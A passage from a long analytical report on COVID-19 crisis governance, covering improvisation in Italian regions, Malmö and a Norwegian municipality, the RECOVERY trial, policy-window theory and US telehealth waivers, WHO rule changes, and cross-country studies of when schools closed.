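The next day a man from Vo' Euganeo, a town of about 3,300 people in Veneto, became the first person in Italy known to have died of COVID-19. Within hours the regional government decided to seal off the town and test everybody in it. The national pandemic plan provided for local lockdowns but not for mass testing. Andrea Crisanti, a microbiologist at the University of Padua, proposed testing everyone again about ten days after the first round. The results showed that many infected people had no symptoms but carried as much virus as those who did, evidence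 of the kind the Danish Health Authority had found lacking in February. On 17 March, 25 days after the death, Crisanti proposed testing and tracing people across the region, including those without symptoms, and Veneto adopted the plan. It could do this partly because its laboratories could process far more swabs than those in other regions.

At first, Emilia-Romagna waited for severely ill patients to reach hospital. Intensive care staff noticed that patients were arriving too late. In the last week of March, the region began sending family doctors and public health teams to find the sick at home. It also copied drive-through testing from South Korea.

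Staff in Lombardy devised good local solutions too, but the regional government was slower to spread them. In the first days it asked about 15 care homes to take patients with milder COVID-19, as the 2006 national plan allowed, and the homes became centres of infection. The region's president, Attilio Fontana, defended its record by saying "we followed the protocols", although a few months later he honoured Malara for breaking them.

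These cases cannot show that improvisation saved lives overall. Lombardy had a much larger outbreak from the start, and news reports did not cover doctors who broke the testing rule and found nothing.

### A Swedish city and a Norwegian municipality

Cedergren and Hassel (2024), in *Building organizational adaptive capacity in the face of crisis*, interviewed 16 people who worked on the response in Malmö, a Swedish city of nearly 350,000. The municipality had written a pandemic plan about ten years earlier, but none of the interviewees from its departments remembered it. Most departments also chose not to activate their general crisis plans, which would have exhausted the main decision-makers in a long crisis. Instead, they set up support teams so that managers could keep ordinary services running.

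At first each department bought its own protective equipment. The municipality then created a central purchasing unit to stop departments from hoarding supplies and competing for them. The planning department, which had less to do, assigned an entire division to 3D-printing masks for the others. The fire service normally spent a fifth of its working time on training and maintenance, and this slack let it improvise cover for staff on sick leave.

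Interviewees credited trust between managers and staff, experience from the arrival of several thousand refugees in 2015, and politicians' assurance that they would settle the costs later. Earlier risk assessments also helped because they had made departments discuss which services could wait, and departments used that knowledge even when they did not use the plans.

*How crises solve organisations* (Haavik, Gjøsund and colleagues, 2025) draws on 37 interviews and 73 observed meetings in a Norwegian municipality over about 18 months. The municipality's emergency plan assumed short, sudden events that would affect only part of the organisation. Early in the pandemic, an adviser whose usual work had stopped offered her help to a director. A leader then asked her to sketch what the pandemic might look like in one, three, six and twelve months. She and two colleagues later formed an informal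 group with members from across the municipality.

The group looked for tasks that several departments were doing separately. One of its first jobs was compiling the weekly information the municipality had to send to higher authorities, which ended some double reporting and freed time for senior managers. Those managers kept their formal authority throughout. After the pandemic, the municipality set up a permanent preparedness unit to meet the same needs. One employee said that such structures "should have been there already", so the improvised group had partly made up for a gap in the organisation's design.

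Both studies rely heavily on people describing their own achievements. Cedergren and Hassel left out departments that the pandemic barely affected. Haavik and colleagues developed their analysis with members of the group they studied, although they also observed the group at work. The survey of 590 local government managers, described earlier, covered far more organisations but in much less detail.

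### Robust governance: fixed aims and local freedom

In *Why we need bricoleurs to foster robust governance solutions in turbulent times*, Carstensen, Sørensen and Torfing (2023) call governance robust if it keeps serving a public purpose during a disruption by changing its methods. They argue that officials should act as bricoleurs, combining tools from rival schools of administration, such as bureaucratic orders, market contracts and voluntary cooperation within networks.

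Their article is conceptual, and its main example comes from the financial crisis of 2008. Danish officials reused a guarantee scheme and principles left over from a banking crisis in the 1990s. They could also negotiate with the banks as a group, and the state eventually made money. Irish officials improvised too, but they had no forum for negotiating with the banks as a group and dealt with them one at a time. Ireland's banks were also in deeper trouble, so the two cases aren't fully comparable. The comparison still suggests that the result of bricolage depends a great deal on what officials already have at hand.

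To study COVID-19 vaccination in Italy, Marta Micacchi and co-workers interviewed 43 officials, health managers and front-line staff in six regions and collected 968 news articles. SDA Bocconi's *To face crises, public administrations must learn to balance order and disorder* summarises the results. The most effective regions set strategy in temporary control rooms but let local staff adapt it, and they used WhatsApp groups as well as official decrees. The balance between central control and local freedom varied by region. The study measured adaptation partly from participants' own accounts, so it may overrate regions whose staff felt good about their work.

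The centre sets the aim and the limits, allocates scarce resources and leaves the method to local staff. In Malmö, school principals could change daily routines without asking, but the central purchasing unit decided who got protective equipment first. The centre also has to notice local solutions that work and spread them. Lombardy was weakest at spreading them. Capano and Toth call the whole arrangement "coordinated autonomy".

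### The RECOVERY trial: nine days from protocol to first patient

The RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in British hospitals with COVID-19, may be the best-documented improvisation of the pandemic. Its leaders, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University, had a draft protocol on 10 March 2020, and the first patient joined nine days later. Large trials usually take months to set up. Even a six-week delay would have moved the start from 19 March to 30 April, about three weeks after deaths in the UK peaked.

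Most of what the RECOVERY trial needed already existed. A national network paid for research staff in hospitals, and NHS records could show which patients had died. Oxford had long experience of large, simple trials, which collect a few facts about very many patients. Dexamethasone, one of the drugs in the trial, was a cheap steroid that doctors had used for about sixty years. Wei Shen Lim, a chest physician in Nottingham, and his colleagues had designed a trial of low-dose steroids for pandemic influenza and kept it "in hibernation" until it was needed. Lim became one of RECOVERY's investigators.

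The organisers' main invention was the way they combined these parts. One protocol compared several drugs with usual care. Doctors could enrol a patient online in minutes, a computer assigned the treatment at random, and staff filled in one short form at the end. Regulators and an ethics committee approved the trial within days. The UK's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients and not to give unproven drugs outside trials. The organisers also added and dropped treatments, so they were still designing the trial while running it. *Fast Response to Superspreading* calls this kind of combination "prepared improvisation".

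On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, the organisers announced that dexamethasone saved lives. The full results, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared 2,104 patients assigned to the drug with 4,321 who received only usual care.

| Support when the patient joined | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
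| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The drug cut age-adjusted deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. It did not help patients receiving neither and may have harmed them, although that difference could be due to chance. The NHS began recommending the drug the same day. NHS England later estimated that by March 2021 it had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide, though such estimates can only be rough.

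Doctors improvising on their own could hardly have discovered that dexamethasone reduced deaths. If a doctor gave it to 100 patients on oxygen, the RECOVERY trial's figures imply that about 23 would die instead of 26, but chance alone often moves such a count by four or more. Many hospitals around the world were meanwhile giving patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in the hope that it worked. In RECOVERY, 27 per cent of patients assigned to it died, against 25 per cent of those who received usual care. Both drugs had seemed worth trying in March, and doctors could learn which one worked only by comparing patients given each drug with similar patients who were not.

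### What the published cases leave out

Researchers and journalists hear mostly about improvised solutions that worked. Capano and Toth expect that other cases never became public, and the failures among them are probably the hardest to find. *Pandemic, power and paradox*, the introduction to a journal issue on improvising during COVID-19, repeats the observation of contributors Meisiek and Stanway that empirical research on learning from improvisation "remains scarce".

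There is even less evidence on speed. None of the Italian, Swedish or Norwegian studies estimates how many days improvisation saved. RECOVERY has exact dates, but nobody ran a comparison trial with the same staff and no prepared parts. A fairer test would compare similar offices facing the same unexpected task, some with freedom to deviate and some without, and record how long each took and what it got wrong.

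Carstensen and colleagues also point out three weaknesses of bricolage. People who start from familiar tools may never look for better ones, and a patchwork of quick fixes may not fix the cause of a problem. Officials who care mainly about whether something works may neglect the law and the people who should have had a say. The Danish bank rescue had the first two weaknesses to some degree. Officials blamed unprofessional small banks, as they had in the 1990s, and overlooked the danger from the country's largest bank.

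### Preparing to improvise, and signs of harm

An institution can write simple protocols before a crisis and leave blanks for facts it can only learn once the crisis begins. RECOVERY's organisers could swap one drug for another without redesigning the enrolment form. A regulator could agree in advance on a one-page incident report and a method for comparing two remedies, and fill in the names later.

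Staff also need permission to deviate from guidance. Malara got hers only by accepting the blame if she was wrong, which most people would refuse to do. A better rule would let front-line staff deviate when the step uses few resources, is reversible and is lawful, provided they record the reason and report it within a day. The institution would then take responsibility for honest mistakes. Deviations that need more resources should require approval from a named person who can answer within hours.

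People improvise together more easily when they already know each other, and the crew at Mann Gulch did not. Capano and Toth recommend rotating staff between jobs, which builds acquaintance as well as skill. They also recommend drills. A fully scripted drill mostly trains people to follow scripts, so organisers should include surprises, such as removing the main supplier, the person in charge or the computer system halfway through. These recommendations are plausible, but they rest on theory and on cases picked for their success, and Capano and Toth did not compare trained with untrained staff.

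Harmful improvisation is easiest to spot where the work of several teams overlaps. For example, offices bid against each other for the same supplies, ask the same people for the same figures, or treat the same risk in opposite ways. In Malmö, one department cancelled face-to-face activities for people with special needs while the housing agency went on meeting tenants in person. Each choice may have been reasonable, but somebody should have compared them. Other signs are a workaround that nobody has written down, a workaround that affects people who don't know about it, and a temporary fix that is still running after several weeks although nobody has checked whether it works.

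## Using the moment of crisis to change policy, and keeping the change

Some improvised measures work well enough to keep, but keeping them usually takes a change in the law. Legislatures are normally slow, but in a crisis they sometimes take only days to pass a proposal that had been pending for years. Two theories from American political science explain why.

### Three streams and a window

The political scientist John Kingdon published the first theory in 1984. It describes three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a matter for government. In the policy stream, specialists write proposals and argue over them until they broadly agree. In the politics stream, elections and public opinion change what leaders are willing to support. A policy window opens when the three streams meet, as *Opening windows and closing gaps* explains in its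 analysis of a Canadian ban on tobacco additives. Crises open windows without notice, unlike elections, which open them on a known date.

Somebody has to join the streams, and Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They keep a proposal ready and present it as the answer to whatever problem has people's attention. A crisis creates the problem and usually some of the political will, but someone still has to write the proposal.

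The theory is better at explaining how laws pass than what happens to them afterwards, so the Canadian analysis borrows from a different theory to study how officials carried out the ban. Analysts can also find a policy window behind almost any law once it has passed.

### Why long stillness ends in large jumps

The second theory, punctuated equilibrium, was set out by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones in 1993. It predicts that policy will barely change for years and then change a lot at once. *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context* (Shafi and Mallinson, 2023) attributes this pattern to the friction that democracies deliberately build into their institutions to prevent the arbitrary use of power, and to decision-makers being able to attend to only a few issues at a time. *Re-thinking the coronavirus pandemic as a policy punctuation* (Hogan, Howlett and Murphy,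 2022) adds that groups with a monopoly over a policy can keep new ideas and people out of the discussion.

Suppose a policy falls behind events by one unit a year. A government that could change policy freely would correct it by one unit every year. But if hearings, vetoes and crowded agendas block any change until the gap reaches ten units, the policy stays the same for nine years and moves ten units in the tenth.

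A crisis can bring the jump forward in two ways. If the gap is six units and the barrier is ten, a crisis that widens the gap by four will cause a large change. A crisis that lowers the barrier to six will also cause a change at once, but a smaller one, and the government would have acted four years later anyway.

### What the theories predict about speed

A crisis mainly shortens the time it takes to agree on a reform, not the time it takes to write one. Suppose a reform takes nine months to write, and agreement takes four years in normal times but two weeks in a crisis. A reform already written when the crisis begins passes in two weeks. One that officials start writing that day needs nine and a half months, and it will probably fail if attention fades after six. Officials can write faster under pressure, but they have less time to find mistakes. We should therefore expect most reforms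 that pass quickly in a crisis to have been written before it began.

### The telehealth waivers of March 2020

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, paid for very little remote care before 2020. Patients generally had to live in a rural area and travel to an approved site, such as a clinic, to see a doctor by video (KFF, *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth*, 2026). A group of senators had been trying to loosen these rules since 2016 with a bill called the CONNECT for Health Act. A new version, announced in October 2019, would have let the health secretary waive the limits when necessary (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2019).

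When Congress began work on emergency spending for the coronavirus, health technology groups asked it to include a waiver of telehealth restrictions. They took the text from the CONNECT bill, according to an account published by the office of Rep. David Schweikert, a House sponsor of the bill. Healthcare IT News' *Congress waives telehealth restrictions for coronavirus screening* reported that the Senate passed the package 96 to 1. The president signed it on 6 March 2020, 35 days after the health secretary declared a public health emergency.

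On 17 March, Medicare's administrators announced that they would pay for remote visits made since 6 March (American Society of Echocardiography, 2020). According to KFF, 6.9 per cent of eligible patients in traditional Medicare used telehealth in the first quarter of 2020 and 46.7 per cent in the second.

The speed fits the prediction, but the waiver had two advantages besides a text that was already written. Remote appointments were an obvious response to a contagious disease, and the waiver was part of a spending bill that almost nobody wanted to oppose.

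A broader version of the proposal failed the same week. The same groups and several House sponsors of the CONNECT bill wanted the secretary to be able to waive the limits in any public health or national emergency. Congress restricted the waiver to the coronavirus, according to mTelehealth's *TELEHEALTH’S BIG MOMENT, WITH CAVEATS*. The broader version had much the same supporters and could have gone into the same spending bill, so a lack of preparation cannot explain its failure. Lawmakers were probably willing to solve only the immediate problem. A ready proposal seems to help only to the extent that it addresses the problem getting attention.

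A proposal can also fail at the last step. South Korea's president vetoed a nursing act in 2023, while the pandemic was still recent, and parliament passed a new version the following year. *The Legislative Trajectory of Korea's Nursing Act* uses Kingdon's theory to examine the roles of the veto and political realignment.

### Was COVID-19 a true break?

Researchers disagree about how far the pandemic changed the direction of policy. In 2020 Amri and Drummond applied punctuated equilibrium theory to the pandemic, mainly in Canada. They argue that problems governments had neglected for years, such as poorly coordinated health care and gaps in income support, made the crisis worse. Officials with a reputation for slowness then moved quickly because they had to. Hogan and colleagues associate Amri and Drummond with the view that COVID-19 was a "paradigmatic punctuation", a break in the basic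 ideas behind policy.

Hogan and colleagues think that view overstates what happened. They point out that an event can start a line of policy, reinforce it, turn it in a new direction, change its speed or end it. They reserve the term "critical juncture" for a turn that closes off important alternatives for good. In their view, COVID-19 mostly changed the speed of policy by removing obstacles to changes already under way, which they call path clearing. The British government, for example, had already proposed an overhaul of rail franchising and went ahead sooner because of the pandemic. Studies of the health service in Britain and of the European Union's climate policy found that the pandemic sped up change there too. In areas further from the crisis, it sometimes slowed reform by taking up the government's attention.

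Earlier research also gives reason to doubt that crises transform policy. Starke and co-workers, cited by Hogan and colleagues, examined four crises over fifty years in four welfare states and found little fundamental change, which they suggested was due to threat rigidity. In *From crisis to reform*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) also doubt that a crisis leads to reform by itself, and think that much depends on how people frame the crisis.

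The path-clearing argument is persuasive for the cases its supporters cite, but it is hard to test. Nearly every reform has some earlier version, so an analyst can call almost any change an acceleration. Telehealth could be called an acceleration because senators had promoted it for years, or a break from earlier policy because limits that had kept most Medicare patients from using it at home disappeared within weeks. Choosing between these descriptions would require knowing whether Congress would have lifted the limits soon without the pandemic.

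The pattern also varies from place to place. In *Path Clearing, Policy Acceleration or Trend Reinforcement*, Gore, Bimpson and colleagues looked for four types of punctuation in British local government. They found evidence of all four, and the patterns were inconsistent even within a single authority, so one label for the whole pandemic is unlikely to be accurate. Hogan and colleagues also wrote after only two years, and admitted that this was too soon to tell which changes would last.

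### What was still in force at the end of 2026

| Change | Agreed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most Medicare telehealth waivers | March 2020 | In force until 31 December 2027 |
| Medicare telehealth at home for mental health care | December 2020 | Permanent |
| Amended International Health Regulations | 1 June 2024 | In force since 19 September 2025, except in states that rejected them |
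| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 20 May 2025 | Not in force and not yet open for signature |

The telehealth waivers have lasted nearly seven years, but mostly through temporary extensions. They lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down, and Congress restored them retroactively on 12 November. They expired again on 30 January 2026, and Congress restored them within days, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. KFF reported in March that Congress had still not scheduled a vote on a new version of the CONNECT bill, which would make several of the changes permanent.

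Patients have kept part of the new habit, with 12.5 per cent of those eligible using telehealth in the second quarter of 2025, nearly twice the level before the pandemic. Lawmakers still worry mainly about fraud and cost. The evidence for widespread fraud is weak, since the health department's inspector general found high-risk billing by only 0.2 per cent of telehealth providers in the pandemic's first year. The concern about cost is better founded, because visits and spending per person rose modestly in areas where patients used telehealth more.

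The same friction that delayed the telehealth reform now threatens it, because the waivers end unless a majority acts again. The deadlines also became tied to budget disputes that had little to do with telehealth. Prescribing controlled drugs remotely has a separate deadline (Kyles, 2026, *Telehealth waivers secure through 2027, watch controlled Rx deadlines*).

### Two ways to change international health rules

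The International Health Regulations are the binding rules under which WHO declares international emergencies. Governments had last rewritten them in 2005, after SARS. The United States proposed a package of amendments in January 2022, and other countries added their own until there were more than 300. Member states adopted a much smaller set in 2024.

The amended rules create a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that causes or threatens serious disruption. The Director-General declares it through the same procedure as the older alert.

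The new level gives the word "pandemic" the legal force it lacked in 2020, but it will save time only if the Director-General declares it early. Member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which would have covered events short of an international emergency. That alert might have been more useful than the new level in late January 2020, while WHO's expert committee was still divided.

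The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, explains that amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every member state that does not reject them by a deadline. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments, including the United States, Germany and Brazil. Seven of them did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, and they planned to withdraw their rejections afterwards. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency before they withdraw them, states will disagree about whether that level of alert legally exists.

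The Pandemic Agreement has the opposite default, binding only states that ratify it. Member states adopted it by consensus after more than three years of negotiation, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). But no country can sign it until member states also adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs developed from them. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

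Governments have disagreed over the annex since talks began in July 2025. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African countries want pathogen samples and data to stay with countries or regions, and want manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract before they get access. The European Union has proposed a different model. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes disagreement over where samples and data should be held, who may use them and when a manufacturer's obligations begin.

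In May 2026, member states gave themselves another year to finalize the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). In September, one of the agreement's original negotiators warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Governments were still aiming for May 2027 when their talks ended in November (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

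The contrast partly supports the prediction about ready texts. Governments had existing regulations to amend, but their only scheme for sharing pathogens was limited to influenza. The annex also deals with a harder question because it affects who gets scarce vaccines first, which a finished draft from 2019 would not have settled.

### What to have ready, and how a rushed reform shows its faults

An institution that hopes to use a crisis to change policy should write the legal text in advance and ask the people who would apply it to try it on ordinary cases. The telehealth waiver had the kind of mistakes such a trial can catch. On 5 March 2020, the day before the president signed the law, the Alliance for Connected Care pointed out in *Congress Acts to Make Telemedicine Available to Seniors During Coronavirus* (2020) that the waiver covered only patients who had an established relationship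 with their provider from the past three years. The waiver also left out people who had only recently joined Medicare. Congress fixed the problem for new members in its next coronavirus law and widened the health secretary's powers in a third, all within three weeks. It could make these repairs quickly because it was still passing emergency laws, but an institution with only one chance to legislate would have had to keep the flawed text.

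It also helps to prepare two versions of a reform, a narrow one for the emergency and a broader one that could become permanent. The narrow version should specify what happens when it expires, who will decide whether to keep it and what evidence they will need. Officials can then start collecting that evidence on the first day. The expiry date should fall well away from budget deadlines. Where the rules allow either, a reform that takes effect unless somebody objects will usually come into force sooner than one that needs each party's consent, though it may provoke more objections.

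The main danger of this approach is that a crisis favours whichever proposal is ready, which may not be the best one. Hogan and colleagues cite Naomi Klein's work on how people exploit national crises to establish new policies or regimes. Publishing and debating a draft before a crisis reduces this danger, and New Zealand's Royal Commission wanted a pandemic act for much the same reason.

Some faults of a rushed reform show within days, when front-line staff find that the rules exclude people the reform was obviously meant to help. Others take years to appear. The law may cover only the last crisis, officials may keep extending it without reviewing it, or people may depend on the legislature to restore their rights retroactively each time the law lapses.

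## Which factors predicted speed when countries are compared

Cases such as Taiwan and the UK can show how a factor worked in one place, but not whether it generally makes governments faster. Several research groups therefore compared many countries' responses in the spring of 2020. Competent, well-prepared governments mostly closed their schools later than others.

### Europe: three times as many cases before schools closed

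Toshkov and colleagues compared 31 countries (the 27 EU members plus the UK, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland). They recorded how many confirmed cases each country had when its government announced school closures and when it announced a national lockdown. They then tested nearly 30 national characteristics one at a time, adjusting only for population.

The main measure of competence was the World Bank's score for government effectiveness, which covers the quality of public services and the civil service. Countries one standard deviation higher on this score had nearly three times as many cases when they closed their schools. If cases double every three days, that difference amounts to a delay of about five days. Countries also acted later if they were richer, if their people trusted one another more, or if their governments routinely consulted outside experts early in policymaking.

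More centralised countries acted sooner, as the theory predicts. So did countries with a separate health ministry, rather than one shared with, say, social affairs. In a model that adjusted for the date of the first case, a separate ministry was associated with 60 per cent fewer cases at school closure, equivalent to acting about four days sooner. A medically trained minister was associated with 73 per cent fewer, or nearly six days. The link with a separate ministry was borderline significant. It may also partly reflect some other feature of Eastern Europe, where governments tend to have one. Coalitions, minority governments and second chambers of parliament made no clear difference, perhaps because cabinets took most of the early decisions.

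### Worldwide: democracies closed schools sooner, effective governments later

Cronert's study covered up to 170 countries from 28 January to 7 April 2020. It used survival analysis to compare only countries that had reported their first case on the same day. It adjusted for region, each country's current case count and the virus's spread in neighbouring countries.

*Precaution and Proportionality in Pandemic Politics*, the study's supplement, gives the full results. One more point on a ten-point democracy scale raised the daily chance of closing schools by about 35 per cent, while one more point of government effectiveness lowered it by about 32 per cent.

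Cronert also converted these figures into days. Going from Turkey's level of democracy to Chile's brought school closure forward by 8 to 11 days. Going from Egypt's level of government effectiveness to Italy's delayed closure by about 8 days.

Cronert argues that elected leaders favour a precautionary response because they fear blame for doing too little, while professional agencies favour a proportional one. Four countries illustrate the combinations.

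| Country | Democracy (0–10) | Government effectiveness (0–10) | Schools closed (2020) | Days after first confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | 6.4 | 4.3 | 12 March | 7 days before it |
| Egypt | 1.8 | 4.3 | 15 March | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 8.7 | 8.3 | 18 March (announced) | 47 |
| Singapore | 3.9 | 10.0 | 7 April | 75 |

El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, argued that if Italy, South Korea and Germany were not prepared for the pandemic, his country was much less prepared. Egypt's education minister rejected public calls to close schools and warned of damage to tourism and the stock exchange. Singapore's education minister said the country still had other options. Boris Johnson said on 12 March that closing British schools could do more harm than good, but announced their closure six days later.

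Other countries do not fit the pattern. Bahrain scores only 1.2 for democracy and a fairly high 5.9 for effectiveness, yet it closed its schools two days after its first case.

Effective governments were also later to close workplaces and restrict movement, but they were quicker to introduce comprehensive testing, contact tracing and public information campaigns. A study of school closures alone would rank Singapore among the slowest governments in the world, even though it had begun screening travellers from Wuhan on 2 January.

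### Why would capable governments wait?

They may have been slower because the virus reached them first, before anyone knew how serious it was. When Toshkov and colleagues adjusted for the date of the first case, national income and hospital capacity, the difference between countries one standard deviation apart fell from nearly threefold to about twofold, equivalent to a drop from five days to three. Cronert found slower closure even among countries with the same date of first case, so early arrival probably explains only part of the delay.

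The dates in Cronert's supplement suggest that the remaining delay was short. The 15 European countries ranked highest for government effectiveness had a median of 336 recorded cases when their first schools closed, and the other 16 had about 36. If cases double every three days, growing from 36 to 336 takes about ten days. But the median date of nationwide closure was Monday 16 March in the first group and Friday 13 March in the second, only one school day apart. These dates exclude Germany, which closed its schools state by state.

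Capable governments may also have had better alternatives to closing schools. Their quicker testing and tracing support this explanation, as does Singapore's record. The UK fits it less well, because it gave up its main alternative, widespread community testing, in mid-March, before it closed its schools.

Another explanation is that capable governments listen more to experts who want a proportional response. To test this, Cronert replaced the effectiveness score with survey ratings from country specialists of how professional the civil service was and how much it influenced policy. Each additional point of influence lowered the daily chance of school closure by 27 to 37 per cent, depending on the model. The link with professionalism was weaker and was no longer significant after further adjustments.

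The European finding on outside experts is consistent with this. The Danish files show one way it can happen, as the health authority advised against closing schools until ministers overruled it. However, the survey dates from 2015 and was about officials in general, so it only roughly measures how much influence epidemiologists had in 2020.

Toshkov and colleagues prefer a fourth explanation, false confidence. In their view, weaker governments knew they could not cope with a large outbreak and acted early, while stronger ones believed they could handle it later. They add that some Eastern European governments became overconfident after a successful spring and acted slowly in the autumn. Those governments' capacity can hardly have changed much in six months, so this is some evidence that confidence mattered. But by then the public was also more tired of restrictions, and opposition parties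 were less willing to support such measures.

European countries with more hospital beds closed schools sooner, which is evidence against the idea that governments waited because they trusted their hospitals. In Cronert's global data, however, each additional bed per 1,000 people lowered the daily chance of closure by about 14 per cent, though this result was only borderline significant. Confidence in plans and institutions may have mattered more than confidence in hospitals. The best evidence for this comes only from the UK, where the inquiry found that officials had assured the prime minister that pandemic planning was robust.

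Of the four explanations, expert influence and better alternatives have the most direct support across countries. False confidence is plausible for the UK but largely untested elsewhere. A government with strong agencies could have delayed for all four reasons at once.

### The puzzle of the preparedness scores

The Global Health Security Index rates countries' capacity to handle health emergencies. In Europe, countries with higher scores were significantly slower to restrict movement, and countries that had recently updated their pandemic plans were no faster than others. Toshkov and colleagues call the index result perplexing and cite another study in which the index failed to predict responses among wealthy countries.

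Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers measured speed, because better-prepared countries detect more of their infections and so look slower than they were. If two countries have equally large outbreaks and close their schools on the same day, but one detects three times as large a share of its infections, that country will appear to have waited for three times as many cases. A threefold difference in testing could explain the entire gap in measured speed between European countries with more and less effective governments, and after adjustment a twofold difference would be enough.

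Cronert checked for this problem by assuming that the least democratic and least effective countries reported their cases a week late and missed half of them. The results hardly changed. But the check altered the figures for only 17 per cent of countries, so it could not correct for differences in testing among the rest, including most of Europe.

A preparedness score also measures what a country could do, not whether its leaders will decide to do it. A country can have excellent laboratories and a recent plan that calls for waiting, as the British influenza plan did. High scores are therefore not a good reason to expect a government to act early, though the scores are only weak evidence that preparation causes delay. Effective governments were quicker to test and trace contacts, which suggests that capacity helps with the measures that depend on it.

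### Does democracy speed up a response or slow it down?

Cronert's finding that democracies acted sooner conflicts with two others. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) found that stronger democracies were slower to adopt restrictions within the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In the European comparison, freer countries were also slower, although this link disappeared once the model included trust between citizens.

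The studies may conflict mainly because they included different countries. On Cronert's ten-point scale, all 31 European countries except Hungary score above 6, while countries worldwide range from 0.15 to 9.1. A comparison within Europe therefore cannot show what happens when a country has no competitive elections. The freest European countries also tend to be the richest and best governed, so freedom may appear to cause delays that have another cause.

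Cronert's global study can better separate democracy from effectiveness because it includes poorly run democracies and well-run autocracies. It found that going from low to high democracy brought closure forward by 12 to 16 days in countries with low government effectiveness, but by only five to seven days where effectiveness was high. Among rich countries, the benefit of democracy may therefore be too small to detect, or other differences may hide it.

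Competition between parties seems to account for most of the benefit. When Cronert measured competition and voter turnout separately, only competition clearly predicted earlier closure. This fits the idea that leaders feared losing votes, although the data cannot show their motives. Democracies were no quicker to tell people to stay at home, so the finding does not extend to every restriction.

### Countries copied one another

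More than 40 of the 173 countries in Cronert's data began closing schools on the same day, Monday 16 March 2020. Their outbreaks were at very different stages. Gabon had recorded one case and Switzerland 2,200. National characteristics alone do not easily explain why so many countries acted on the same day.

Sebhatu and colleagues think governments were copying one another. Four of the five restrictions they examined spread to about 80 per cent of OECD countries within two weeks in March. When nobody knows whether a measure works, a government that adopts it along with others is less exposed to blame than one that waits. Counting earlier adopters could not prove imitation, since all the countries faced the same virus, so the researchers looked at nearby countries, whose decisions should matter more if governments were copying one another.

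The study found that governments followed their neighbours, and that stronger democracies were more responsive to them. *Follow my leader*, a short summary of the work, concludes that neighbours' decisions seem to have influenced timing more than the state of the epidemic did. However, distance is an imperfect test of imitation, because neighbouring countries exchange travellers and infections as well as ideas.

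*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) followed OECD countries until March 2022 and found that governments tightened restrictions when their neighbours did, but showed no sign of following them when they relaxed. A shared outbreak could also produce some of this pattern, though it would not obviously affect only the tightening. The paper suggests that governments may have kept some measures too long as a result.

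One study found that countries with weaker institutions copied other countries' policies more, whereas Sebhatu and colleagues found more copying in stronger democracies. The two studies cover different periods and measure different qualities of government, so both findings may be correct.

Copying can speed up a government's response if a neighbour acts early, or delay it if the surrounding countries hesitate.

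The sociologist Joppke (2026) objects in *Neoliberalism and the COVID-19 Pandemic* that studies like that of Toshkov and colleagues explain why some governments closed schools a little sooner than others but overlook the more interesting fact that nearly all of them closed them. National characteristics indeed cannot explain why lockdown, which hardly anyone had planned for, became normal within a few weeks. But the small differences in timing are still worth studying, because cases could more than double in four days.

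### Party politics mattered little at first

Toshkov and colleagues found that governments led by right-wing or more authoritarian parties acted somewhat sooner. Other research casts doubt on how much politics mattered in the first wave. In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer compared the strictness of restrictions in 26 European democracies, scored on an index from 0 to 100. Between 25 March and 9 May 2020, party ideology, voting systems, civil liberties and trust between citizens explained almost none of the differences. From October 2020 to May 2021, several of these factors did matter. For example, governments led by parties further to the right were stricter, and those in more trusting societies were more lenient.

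Plümper and Neumayer give two reasons: in the first wave, governments knew of few alternatives to broad restrictions, and voters rallied behind whoever was in charge. By the autumn, there was more evidence to argue over, and opposing restrictions could win votes. However, the study measured strictness rather than speed, and most of these countries had already closed their schools when its first period began. Its results therefore do not rule out a political influence on which countries moved first in early March.

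Egger, Magni Berton and colleagues (2021), in *I do it my way*, studied 23 European countries and reached a different conclusion. Trust, national resources and experience of democracy were more closely related than outbreak size to how strict restrictions and enforcement were. But the study tested each factor separately, and trusting countries are often also rich, long-established democracies, which makes the effects hard to separate. Plümper and Neumayer tested their factors together, which should make their result more reliable, although 26 countries are few for a model with a dozen factors.

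The evidence on centralisation is similarly divided. Centralisation was associated with faster action in Europe, but Cronert found no significant link worldwide between the strength of local and regional governments and the timing of school closure. Jensen, Lynggaard and Kluth, in *Comparing 31 European Countries Responses to the Covid-19 Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 43 countries and regions that found little difference between unitary and federal states. Many federations centralised decisions once the crisis began, which would have reduced the difference.

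Cronert's main analysis dated each country's closure by the first one anywhere in the country, which makes federations look faster than they would if only nationwide closures counted. Germany's date, for example, is 26 February, when it had only 27 recorded cases.

### How much 31 countries can show

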